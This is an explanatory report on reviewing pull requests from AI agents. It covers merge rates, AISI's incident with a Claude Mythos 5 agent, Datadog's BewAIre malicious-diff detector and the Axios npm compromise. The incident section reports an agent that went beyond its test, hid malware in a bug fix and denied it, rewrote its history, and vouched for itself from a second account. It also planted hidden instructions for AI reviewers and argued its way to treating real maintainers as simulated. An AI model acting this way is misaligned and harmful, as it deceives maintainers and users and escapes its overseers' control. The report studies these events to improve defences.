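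Four weaknesses accounted for most of the 853 warnings. The most common, at 36.2%, was inefficient regular expressions, text-matching patterns that an attacker can sometimes use to make a program hang. However, 289 of the 306 warnings about regular expressions came from just 15 rejected Copilot pull requests, so the high percentage doesn't show that the weakness was widespread. Another 13.0% of warnings concerned command injection, the fault in Bai and colleagues' example, and 10.3% concerned path traversal, where a crafted file name gives access to files outside the intended folder. Hard-coded credentials made up 5.7%.

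The warnings had little visible connection with the reviewers' decisions. The study's breakdown by agent adds up to new warnings in 51 of 354 merged pull requests (14%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13%). If reviewers had regularly caught these weaknesses, one would expect a clear difference between the two groups, though Semgrep raises false alarms and some maintainers may have rightly dismissed a warning. Maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of the rejections, and another 12.3% were closed for inactivity. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of agents' pull requests that drew no discussion, also found that the pull requests' effect on vulnerabilities did not influence whether projects accepted them.

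Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used a broader search, checked every result by hand, and found 1,293 security-related pull requests. Projects merged 61.5% of the 1,130 that were no longer open. Rabbi and colleagues' rate is similar, at 61.8%, when open pull requests are excluded. The 52.4% they report includes those in the total.

By comparison, projects merged 77.3% of agents' other pull requests and 79.2% of security-related pull requests written by people in the same repositories. Reviewers also took longer to decide on agents' security-related changes, a median of 3.9 hours compared with under seven minutes for agents' other changes. Siddiq and colleagues interpret this as heightened scrutiny, which is partly right, because the security-related changes also drew more than twice as many comments.

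Size explains much of the gap in merge rates, however. When the study compared pull requests with descriptions of similar length, projects merged security-related ones as often as the others in the short and medium groups. In the group with the longest descriptions, they merged 53.4% of the security-related ones and 60.2% of the others. Description length is a crude measure of size, but the pattern suggests that reviewers are warier of big changes than of security-related ones. The tennis club's pull request is about fifteen lines long, and a short description of the booking fix would put it among the changes that projects merge most often.

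## The malicious pull request from a Claude Mythos 5 agent

In late July 2026, an AI agent running on Claude Mythos 5 submitted a pull request on GitHub that combined a plausible bug fix with something harmful. Anthropic restricts this model to selected organisations for security work. The agent was taking a cybersecurity test set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The project it targeted had nothing to do with the test, and its maintainer refused the change. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August with a longer technical report, describes what happened.

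### The test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked in a virtual machine isolated from AISI's other systems but had open internet access so that it could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests and actions, to measure the most that the models could do.

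In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI has not established that the two models ran under matching conditions, so the gap may not be entirely due to the models. The 19 actions were not independent, since most were part of one agent's attempt to get its code merged.

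### From submission to refusal

That agent had failed to solve the challenge by the intended route. It searched the internet for words connected with the exercise and found a repository whose name matched one of them. It also found a developer whose email domain matched an entry in the record of recent network lookups on the agent's own machine. From these coincidences it wrongly concluded that the software was in use inside the range and that an infected version would reach the target machine through an automatic update.

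It then opened a pull request to fix a crash, with a note that it had reviewed the code itself and considered it ready to merge. The fix reportedly worked, but the pull request also contained hidden malware that would have infected anyone developing the project. The malware would also have infected anyone who later downloaded the program, because the release workflow builds the installers from the main branch.

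A bystander read the diff and warned publicly that it contained malware. The agent denied this and rewrote its branch's history to remove the evidence. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, it also claimed that the suspicious code was an accidental leftover from private testing. It was actually replacing one version of the malware with another, and used three versions in all. The agent then used a second account to pose as a user of the software and vouch for the code. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons. The run lasted about 34 hours.

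The bystander had also run the agent's code in an isolated environment, although reports differ on when. SC Media, drawing on an interview by Reuters, says he did this after the argument with the two accounts. The Hacker News says he first tested a script from a bug report that the agent had planted, and then warned the maintainer. He may have run more than one piece of code. The agent briefly gained control of the isolated environment and looked there for GitHub credentials, but retrieved nothing. If he had run the script on his everyday computer, he could well have lost his own credentials.

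### Which control stopped what

AISI found out separately. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff looked at the agent's activity and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

The maintainer's refusal kept the malware out of the project and the shutdown stopped the agent, but neither would have been enough alone. If the maintainer had already merged the change, ending the run would have left the malware in the main branch. The refusal left the agent free to try elsewhere, and AISI found that it had considered continuing under a new identity. The agent had also emailed the maintainers under false names. SC Media reports that some of those messages carried malware meant to capture GitHub credentials, which the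 agent could have used to merge the refused pull request itself, unless the project required a second person's approval.

AISI's detection was also partly lucky. The out-of-bounds behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The general-purpose monitoring reacted to the traffic's unusual route and did not detect that an agent was submitting malware to strangers. If the agent had used an ordinary connection throughout, AISI might have learned of the pull request from the maintainer or from GitHub, or not at all.

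Limits on outbound traffic would have taken effect earlier. The Hacker News reports that work on an allowlist, a list of the only destinations a machine may contact, had been in AISI's backlog since April because building harder ranges took priority. The allowlist would have needed some care with GitHub, because agents download many of their tools there and a rule permitting all traffic to GitHub would also permit pull requests.

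In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent created 145 repositories containing a malicious installer. Its install script ran in at least 53 containers (isolated environments) belonging to Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating dependencies. No person approved any of this, and no merge was necessary. AISI found no sign that the code escaped from the containers, and GitHub considers it expected behavior for code to run inside them. The containers' isolation limited the damage there, whereas the open-source project relied on somebody noticing the malicious pull request. The agent also deliberately published an access token for its account, and agents in three other runs, including the one with GPT-5.6 Sol, found and used it. GitHub eventually suspended the account.

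AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. This seems right for the pull request, though it may give the usual review process slightly too much credit. The bystander, who had not been assigned to review the change, happened to look at it, knew enough to recognise what he saw, and persisted when two accounts told him he was wrong. Many small projects have nobody like that watching.

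### What a test-only gate would have done

The project had CI, but it never reported a result, so nobody knows whether the change would have passed. According to The Hacker News, the checks never got past GitHub's hold on first-time contributors.

The pull request probably would have passed the tests. The visible fix worked, and the agent had written the hidden code to stay inactive in CI, so even tests designed to detect harmful behavior would have found none. For the same reason, the hold didn't protect the project's secrets from this particular malware. It did prevent the agent from getting passing test results, which the agent would surely have cited in its argument with the bystander and which would have been enough to pass a test-only gate.

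If the project had used such a gate, a maintainer would still have had to approve the CI run and turn on GitHub's auto-merge for the pull request. Both are easy to do for a small crash fix. The change would then have merged as soon as the checks finished, which takes minutes in many projects. The bystander's warning would have helped only if he had posted it before the merge and the maintainer had acted on it. Otherwise, the next release would have delivered the malware to users.

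Later versions of the malware would have been slightly harder to merge, because each push from an outsider would have turned auto-merge off again. But the first version was already malicious, so this protection would have come too late if the gate had merged that version.

The agent was also an outsider, the easiest kind of attacker for a project to defend against. Vercel's system would have sent the July pull request to a person just because it came from an outsider. If the same change had come from a trusted account, neither that rule nor GitHub's hold would have applied.

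### Pressure on reviewers

The second account is the most important part of the incident for diff review. The agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its own denial so that it would look like independent feedback, according to an excerpt of its summarised reasoning in Willison (2026). The first account then thanked the second for its independent verification. The bystander told Reuters that he didn't realise he was arguing with AI agents, and that the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion, which was correct.

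He became less confident because two people who had apparently read the code disagreed with him, which is usually sensible. His mistake was to treat the second account as a separate person. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a change is malicious, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a stranger with no history then endorses it. Suppose also that attackers supply such an endorsement for half of malicious changes, while only one in twenty honest fixes gets one. The endorsement is then ten times as likely for a malicious change, so the odds rise to 90 to 1, or about 99%. These figures are invented, but praise from an unknown account should make a reviewer more suspicious, because it is easy for an attacker to arrange and fairly rare for a small honest fix.

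Running the code in isolation gave the bystander better evidence than an argument would have, because the result didn't depend on anyone's honesty. He also used Claude to help assess the code. A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since malware that stays inactive in CI may also stay inactive in other environments.

The agent also tried to influence software. It hid instructions in a bug report where AI coding tools would read them but people viewing the page wouldn't see them, and it left a fake automated notice that the pull request had been approved and was waiting to be merged. Both could mislead an AI assistant that reads discussions before deciding what to merge. A gate that only checks test results doesn't read comments, so neither would affect it, but it would also have ignored the bystander's warning.

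The rule that would help most is that only approvals by named maintainers should count, and a credible report of malware should block the merge until a maintainer has dealt with it, regardless of how many users say the code is fine. This rule would somewhat delay honest contributors. It would also let a troublemaker hold up good changes with false reports, which maintainers of busy projects may find a real nuisance.

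### Was the test to blame?

Willison finds it unsurprising that agents attacked real targets when AISI had switched off the filters and given them the open internet. AISI partly agrees, accepting that its own choices enabled some of the behaviour. The incident involved a restricted model and unusual settings, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary coding agents submit malware. Those conditions matter much less for judging a merge rule, because the maintainer saw a normal-looking pull request from a new account and would have seen the same thing if a criminal had set the agent up that way on purpose.

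In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt, which led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents in some other runs had the instructions they needed and still went out of bounds. Digital Health Insights reports that AISI cannot confirm that the misconfiguration made the behaviour worse, and that the difficulty of the task may have been enough to cause it.

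No one had told the agents to leave real people alone, either. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training (training meant to make them act as their developers intend) didn't need such an instruction. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic of the phrase "going rogue" who says the agents in Anthropic's own test incidents did exactly what people told them to do. That is only partly true in AISI's case, because the agent was pursuing the goal it had been set, but nobody had asked it to deceive anyone. Ordinary instructions have the same gap, since a developer who asks an agent to fix a broken build doesn't usually list everything it mustn't do along the way.

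### Did the agent take its targets for part of the exercise?

This is the most serious objection, because an agent that attacks someone it believes is simulated has made a factual mistake, which better information might correct. The evidence in August was mixed. The agent had at one point ruled out an attack on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, because it could cause real harm. A few messages before opening the pull request, it reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". Yet it also called the maintainers "personas". AISI was working from summaries of the model's reasoning, which may not have been faithful.

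In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, who had access to the full reasoning, tested the question directly (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They went back to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code and replaced the transcript with a summary of the work so far, as long-running agents routinely do to save space. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet connection was real. With each version, they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

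After about four edits that gave it better information, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits in place.

Mythos 5 went from attacking in every sample to attacking in 3 of 25 (12%) when the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly said not to attack. They are rightly concerned that the number wasn't zero, but the drop suggests that this instruction, which was missing from AISI's original test, would have prevented most attempts of this kind. A company should give its agents such instructions but should not count on them to protect its main branch.

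The researchers also examined Mythos 5's justifications for its conclusions. In one typical case, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other model tested. The researchers describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by training that rewards completing tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm it. Much of their evidence also consists of the model's own statements, which may not reflect what determined its behaviour.

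Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analyzes the same transcripts and confirms the nine out-of-bounds runs. Kumari reports the assessment's main comparison in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When restarted from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of runs, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. So the situation alone doesn't explain the attack. An earlier incident in one of Anthropic's own tests suggests the same. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found that it still took offensive actions after edits to the transcript made the real setting clearer.

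A model that gives good-sounding reasons for a harmful action can mislead reviewers who rely on its explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed the PyPI incident for this reason. Anthropic says its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the GitHub attack, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Both could be true, since the two incidents looked different, but Anthropic is the source of both judgements. It is safer to judge a pull request by its diff and give no weight to the author's account of it.

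AISI said in August that it planned an independent review by METR. In October it was sharing the transcripts and the necessary access with METR, and there were no findings yet. For now, the detailed analyses come from the institute that ran the test and the company that built the model. They agree on most points, but both organisations have a stake in how people interpret the incident.

### Other models in similar situations

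To find out whether the July attack was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges in which an agent could turn to attacking an unrelated outside project after several failed attempts. They tested eight models on these challenges and examined the reasons each gave when it didn't complete an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
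|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) look far better than Mythos 5. But they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, on the other hand, may overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

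The last column matters for merge rules. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, such as trouble creating an account. The researchers suggest that such models would attack more often where attacking is easier. A maintainer who reads diffs is one such obstacle, and a project removes it by merging changes solely because they pass the tests.

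## Datadog's automated review of diffs

In July 2026, a passer-by who happened to read the diff recognised malware from a Claude Mythos 5 agent. Large companies can't rely on that kind of luck. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week in its internal and public repositories. Reading each one for five minutes would take about 833 hours a week, the full working time of about 21 people.

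Datadog instead has a language model read every pull request first and label it benign or malicious. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the system, BewAIre, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. It began as a company hackday experiment and was in daily use by 2025. Datadog now offers it to customers as a preview. The performance figures are Datadog's own.

### From diff to alert

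For each pull request, BewAIre extracts the diff and adds some context, such as the author and the type of repository. The model returns a verdict with a written explanation.

Early on, the model judged small diffs well but did worse on large ones, such as dependency upgrades, where a few harmful lines can sit among hundreds of thousands of harmless ones. BewAIre therefore splits large diffs into pieces, between files where possible and otherwise at line breaks. The model judges each piece in turn, and if it finds any piece malicious, BewAIre classifies the whole pull request as malicious.

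This rule prevents many harmless pieces from outweighing a harmful one, but it also raises the false alarm rate. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pieces, independently of each other, a harmless diff split into seven pieces would have a 6.8% chance (1 − 0.99^7) of being flagged. Splitting also means that the model judges each piece without the context of the rest.

*From single pull requests to full software packages*, by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, describes a second stage that Datadog had added by mid-2026. A cheap model screens everything and clears most of it. Whatever looks suspicious goes to an agent running on a stronger model, which can look up earlier commits, other files, the author's history and the details of any dependency. It may find, for example, that the author's account is a week old. Doutre and colleagues also use the system to scan whole packages, and estimate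 that scanning a median-sized one costs 2.5 cents if 5% of packages reach the second stage. At that price, 10,000 scans would cost $250.

When the model judges a change malicious, Datadog's security staff receive an alert with a link to the pull request and the model's reasons. They decide whether it is a false alarm or an incident. Qian, Blazquez and Hamsen write in *Detect source code attacks with Datadog Code Threat Detection* that the customer version does not post findings in the pull request's comment thread. This seems wise, because a public comment would tell an attacker what gave the change away, and the July incident showed how an author can use a comment thread to argue down a correct warning.

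### How well it detects malicious changes

No collection of malicious pull requests existed, so Datadog spent several months building one. It contains real attacks, simulated attacks written by people and by language models, and harmless changes from the company's own repositories, including some that look risky. Datadog then ran BewAIre in a trial mode for several more months, while security staff checked every alert and used the mistakes to improve the prompt. Datadog's internal attack teams also tried to fool it, though Lamb and colleagues don't report how often the teams succeeded.

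BewAIre's accuracy was above 99.3% on a test set of hundreds of pull requests, but a system that called every change harmless would also be right nearly all the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of malicious changes flagged and the share of harmless changes cleared, is more informative. Lamb and colleagues put it above 93.5%, with false alarms on 0.03% of harmless changes. At exactly 93.5%, the detection rate *d* would satisfy (*d* + 99.97%) / 2 = 93.5%, so *d* would be about 87% and BewAIre would miss about one malicious change in eight.

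The 0.03% figure almost certainly doesn't come from the same test, since even one false alarm among hundreds of pull requests would give a rate above 0.1%. It presumably reflects months of live use, which is a better basis for estimating workload. The estimate of *d* barely depends on this figure.

Datadog also reports that BewAIre caught every malicious commit linked to known compromises of npm packages. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the team seems to have used its collection both to tune the system and to test it, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of famous attacks.

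The second stage raised accuracy on 690 test diffs from 97.4% to 99.86%, or from 18 errors to one, and cut false alarms from 17 to zero. One malicious change therefore appears to have got past both versions. The stronger model reviews only the pull requests that the filter flags, so it couldn't have caught this change if the filter had cleared it. For this reason Datadog made the filter more likely to flag changes and added simple checks around it. For instance, the filter used to accept web addresses that imitated Datadog's own, so an ordinary program now looks for known imitations first.

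The newer system detects 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages and misses about one in 22. Doutre and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not foolproof".

### The weekly alert load

A small change in the false-alarm rate makes a large difference at this volume. Datadog's first prototypes had a rate of over 10%, which would mean more than 1,000 false alarms a week. For comparison, *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) reports that a security reviewer based on Google's Gemma 4 model declined 28 of 608 ordinary pull requests that eight open-source projects had merged, or 4.6%. The rate ranged from zero in two of the projects to 12% in another.

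The table adds an invented rate of 1%. It also assumes that one of the 10,000 weekly pull requests is malicious, that the model has a 90% chance of flagging it, and that a person needs 15 minutes to check an alert.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a week | Hours spent on them | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (BewAIre) | 3 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 1% (invented) | 100 | 25 | 0.9% |
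| 4.6% (*MOSAIC-Bench*) | 460 | 115 | 0.2% |
| 10% (early prototypes) | 1,000 | 250 | 0.09% |

At a 1% false positive rate, one security engineer would spend more than half of the working week on alerts, and about 111 in 112 of them would be false. Most people would start to skim after a month of this. If they then dismissed one real alert in five, the share of attacks caught would fall from 90% to 72%. With three false alarms a week, someone can read each alert properly. A system that detects 87% of attacks and has attentive readers is better than one that detects 95% but has tired readers who dismiss a fifth of the real alerts, because the second system catches only 76% of attacks.

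Alerts are also less trustworthy when attacks are rare. *MalTotal* (2026) describes a scanner that flagged 1,553 of about 120,000 public repositories. Manual review found that 502 of these alarms, about a third, were false, often because remote administration tools do much the same things as malware. The false alarms made up only 0.4% of the repositories scanned, but at that rate Datadog would get about 42 false alarms for every real attack if there were one attack a week.

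Instead of reading the changed code, Lily, the tool in *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), runs it and looks for suspicious requests to the operating system. Lily raised false alarms in 17 of 8,640 checks of harmless commits. At that rate, it would raise about 20 false alarms a week at Datadog's volume.

### A real attack in February 2026

BewAIre flagged a real attack on 27 February 2026. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper recount in *When an AI agent came knocking* how an account that described itself as an autonomous AI agent was searching public projects for faulty workflow files. Microsoft and Aqua Security were also targets, according to InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026). StepSecurity, the security company that disclosed the campaign, found that the attacker had run code in at least four of seven targets and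 stolen a token with write access from one of them.

One of Datadog's public repositories had a workflow file that handled text from pull requests unsafely, so just opening a pull request could run a command on the runner. The agent opened its first pull request at 5:26:25 a.m. UTC. The command ran 17 seconds later and failed, and BewAIre raised an alert 16 seconds after that. About 18 minutes later, the agent opened a second pull request, and its command worked. The agent used the workflow's permissions to push a harmless commit to a new branch. BewAIre also flagged the second pull request.

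The review took about half a minute, far less than any person would need, but that was still too slow to stop the code from running. Other controls limited the damage. Datadog's rules for all its repositories allow changes to the main branch only through pull requests, restrict who can alter release tags, and bar workflows from creating or approving pull requests. The job also had no critical secrets to steal.

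A correct workflow file would have prevented the attack, and Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first attempt. Making CI wait for BewAIre's verdict would probably have stopped both commands, while adding roughly half a minute to each pull request. Even without that wait, Datadog had almost 18 minutes after the first alert to switch off the workflow. It was shortly after midnight in New York, where Datadog has its headquarters, so an automatic response would have been more realistic than a human one. Qian and colleagues say that customers can set up workflows in which an alert triggers an action on GitHub.

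### What the diff shows

BewAIre flags code for reasons other than whether a feature works. When Datadog ran it on the code from an earlier attack on Nx, a build tool, it flagged a publishing script that read an access token and sent it to an address unrelated to the project. Tests of Nx's features would not have covered either step.

Each of the main warning signs also has innocent explanations, which is why false alarms are hard to avoid.

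| Visible in the diff | Common innocent reason | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| A network call that nobody requested | Crash reports or usage statistics | Whether the project already uses the service |
| Encoded text | Images or sample data | Whether the author can supply it in readable form |
| A changed build script or workflow file | Faster or repaired builds | Whether the commands and permissions fit the request |
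| A new dependency | A library that saves work | The package's exact name, publisher and age |
| Lines unrelated to the stated purpose | Tidying of nearby code | Whether they can go into a separate pull request |

The extra line in the tennis club's pull request shows three of these signs. It makes a network call, is in a build script, and is unrelated to a list of bookings.

### Why vulnerability scanners are different

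Many projects already run security scanners on pull requests. These scanners mostly look for vulnerabilities, which Qian and colleagues define as unintended flaws that an attacker can exploit once the program is running. A malicious change can do damage without containing such a flaw.

GitHub's main scanner, CodeQL, builds a model of the code and searches it for vulnerability patterns. On 15 October 2026, GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026) announced an AI companion that covers languages CodeQL doesn't, including PHP and shell scripts. It looks for problems including weak cryptography, missing login protections and unsafe handling of text in database queries, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* reports that GitHub says it detected more than 200 million vulnerabilities between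 January and October.

Some of the categories, such as secrets sent without adequate protection and downloads without integrity checks, can include malicious changes. If the tennis club's build script is a shell script, AI Scan might well flag the extra line. But its findings are advisory and cannot block a merge, so a test-only gate would still merge the change. AI Scan also skips pull requests from forks, which is how strangers normally contribute, so it leaves out the contributors a project has least reason to trust. Both choices are reasonable for a tool that helps developers correct their errors.

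### What diff review misses

Some harmful code never appears in the diff. Mozilla's 0DIN security team showed that a repository with no malicious lines can compromise a developer's machine, because the harmful code arrives only at run time (Help Net Security, *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*).

A reviewer who reads only the summary can miss something in the diff. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a compromised dependency could get OpenAI's coding agent to leave a change out of its summary. OpenAI considered this little worse than the compromised dependency itself.

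Harm can also build up over several pull requests that each look acceptable. The model reviewers in *PRWeaver* (2026) caught between 29% and 60% of such sequences.

Text that accompanies the code can mislead a reviewing model, although *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites one study that found no significant effect on leading models, along with several that found one. Planted text seems to be rare in popular projects. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) searched the README files of the two million most-starred repositories on GitHub and confirmed hidden text aimed at AI in 107 of them, only four of which were attacks. The rate could be much higher among pull requests, because anyone can write one, whereas maintainers control their own README.

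On the same day as the February attack, the agent opened two issues (public bug reports or requests) containing planted instructions for a Claude model that sorts Datadog's incoming issues. The model recognised both attempts and continued its normal task. Hamsen and colleagues don't rely on this happening every time. They cite an estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of getting at least one injection past Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time. If the attempts are independent, that is about 0.24% per attempt. The risk from a single pull request is therefore low, but it grows when an agent can keep submitting them.

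### How to set up the reviewer

Neither a model nor a person should be the only reviewer of their own change. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested 10 leading models and found that they often rated an action or a pull request more favourably when it appeared as their own earlier output. The effect was strongest for work they had just produced, and it shrank or vanished for work by other models or people. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that models had little stable preference for their own code when they had no information about who wrote it. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from reviewing work in the conversation that produced it, so a fresh session should remove much of it.

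A fresh session also helps if a stranger's text has misled the AI author, because the reviewer hasn't read that text unless it is also in the diff. Using a different model as the reviewer is better still, since copies of one model share blind spots. GitHub's Copilot agent scans and reviews its own code and tries to fix any problems before it finishes a pull request, according to *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (GitHub, 2025). This self-review is a good way to catch mistakes, but a project shouldn't count it as the review that permits a merge.

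The reviewer should also have no access to valuable secrets. Hamsen and colleagues advise running a model in a CI step without sensitive credentials, giving it as few tools as possible, and treating its output with as much suspicion as a stranger's input. This is somewhat harder for BewAIre's second stage, an agent that looks up commits and contributor histories, because it needs access to GitHub and reads more text that the change's author controls. Read-only access should be enough for these lookups. Vercel's classifier avoids the problem by having no tools, but it can't investigate an author's history.

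The reviewer also doesn't need the right to merge or approve. BewAIre only raises an alert, and Datadog separately requires approval for pull requests. A false alarm takes someone a quarter of an hour. If BewAIre wrongly calls a malicious change benign, the change still needs approval, whereas at Vercel a mistaken low-risk label can be enough to merge it.

People should decide on high-risk changes, including those to the files that control CI and the build. Codacy's *Detecting Malicious Intent Across AI-Generated Pull Requests* would also treat changes to logging, data export and background jobs as high-risk, because harm spread over several pull requests might come together there. Datadog presents BewAIre as a way to direct human reviewers to where their judgement matters most. The extra work may be modest. At the 7% rate that Ghaleb found for agents' changes to CI configuration, Datadog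 would have about 700 such changes a week, or less than one for each of its thousands of developers.

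## The Axios releases and the one-line update

On 31 March 2026, attackers used a routine-looking update to Axios, a JavaScript library for sending requests over the web, to spread malware. For about three hours, installing the newest version also installed a remote access trojan, malware that lets an outsider control the machine. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) reports in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that Axios is downloaded over 100 million times a week and that 174,000 npm packages depend on it.

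### How the releases reached npm

Solar Designer (2026), in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack [v1.14.1] [0.30.4]*, reproduces the lead maintainer's account of how the attackers got in. About two weeks earlier, they had posed as the founder of a real company and invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. During the meeting, the maintainer saw a notice that something on the computer was out of date. The supposed update was malware that gave the attackers the maintainer's npm login. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* explains that two-factor authentication was on but didn't help, because the attackers controlled the whole computer. Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group, according to Huntress' *axios npm Compromise*. Muncaster (2026), in *AWS Blames North Korean Group for npm Supply Chain Attacks*, reports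 that Amazon's cloud division also blames North Korea.

The attackers published version 1.14.1, for the library's current release line, at 00:21 UTC and version 0.30.4, for an older one, at 01:00. They uploaded both directly to npm. Kurmi (2026), in *axios Compromised on npm*, found no commit or tag in the Axios repository matching 1.14.1. There was apparently no pull request to review, so no merge rule at Axios could have stopped the release.

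Users filed public reports, but the attackers used the maintainer's stolen GitHub account to delete them. A second maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account and couldn't lock it out, so they contacted npm directly. npm removed both versions at 03:15 according to the Axios maintainers, and at about 03:40 according to Tafani-Dereeper. Kurmi also gives 03:15, based on a registry timestamp. If that time is right, 1.14.1 was available for 2 hours 53 minutes and 0.30.4 for 2 hours 15 minutes.

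### What ran at installation

Kurmi compared the 86 files of version 1.14.1 with those of 1.14.0 and found that only package.json, which lists the other packages a program needs, had changed. It listed a new package, plain-crypto-js, which imitates a well-known cryptography library. Nothing in Axios uses this package, but in March 2026 npm ran install scripts by default, and the package's install script fetched the trojan.

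The security company Huntress saw the first infection on a customer's machine 89 seconds after the release, and it saw at least 135 infected machines in all. Help Net Security's *Axios npm packages backdoored in supply chain attack* (2026) cites another security company, Wiz, which estimates that Axios is present in about 80% of cloud and code environments and saw the malware run in 3% of affected environments.

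CI jobs suffered little damage, mostly by luck. Tafani-Dereeper found a programming error that made the Linux version of the trojan crash in containers and CI jobs after it had sent out a first list of files. Without this error, the attackers could have stolen build secrets from many projects in the same three hours.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says that a workflow for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran Axios version 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that proves an app comes from OpenAI. The company concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of the order in which the job's steps ran. It replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. OpenAI blames the workflow for using a floating tag (a label that can point to new code at any time) and for not setting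 a minimum age for new packages.

### What a reviewer would have seen

Suppose the tennis club's booking service uses Axios 1.14.0, and an update bot proposes 1.14.1. Update bots, chiefly Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot, check for new versions of a project's dependencies and open a pull request for each. The diff shows one changed version number in package.json. The tests pass because the library's own code is identical to the previous version's.

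If the club keeps a lockfile in its repository, the diff also shows a new entry for plain-crypto-js. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* (2026) advises teams to search their lockfiles for that name. A careful reviewer might wonder why such a small release needs a cryptography package, but would have to look up the package on npm and read its files to find out. An automated reviewer that can look up packages, like the second stage of Datadog's system, would have had a better chance because it could have found that plain-crypto-js was less than a day old and that Axios never used it.

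Even then, rejecting the update did not protect the CI runner if it had already installed the package. Socket, a company that scans packages for malware, therefore told teams to check their open pull requests and feature branches, as well as their main code, for the bad versions.

### Updates that merged without a person

There is good evidence that projects merged the malicious update automatically. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* counts at least 895 public repositories that moved to a malicious version of Axios, the first through a Dependabot commit about five minutes after the release. Of the 527 repositories GitGuardian could still examine, 313 received the change directly on a branch and 214 received it through a pull request. Bots opened 154 of those pull requests. Projects merged 95 of the 154 into the main branch, and a bot account did the merging in 50 cases,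 or about a third of the pull requests that bots had opened.

One of these repositories belongs to JHipster, a tool that generates web applications. Its update pull request appeared 40 minutes after the release and merged 16 minutes later. A workflow file turned on GitHub's auto-merge for every Dependabot update except major ones, which change the first part of the version number. Any required tests had presumably passed.

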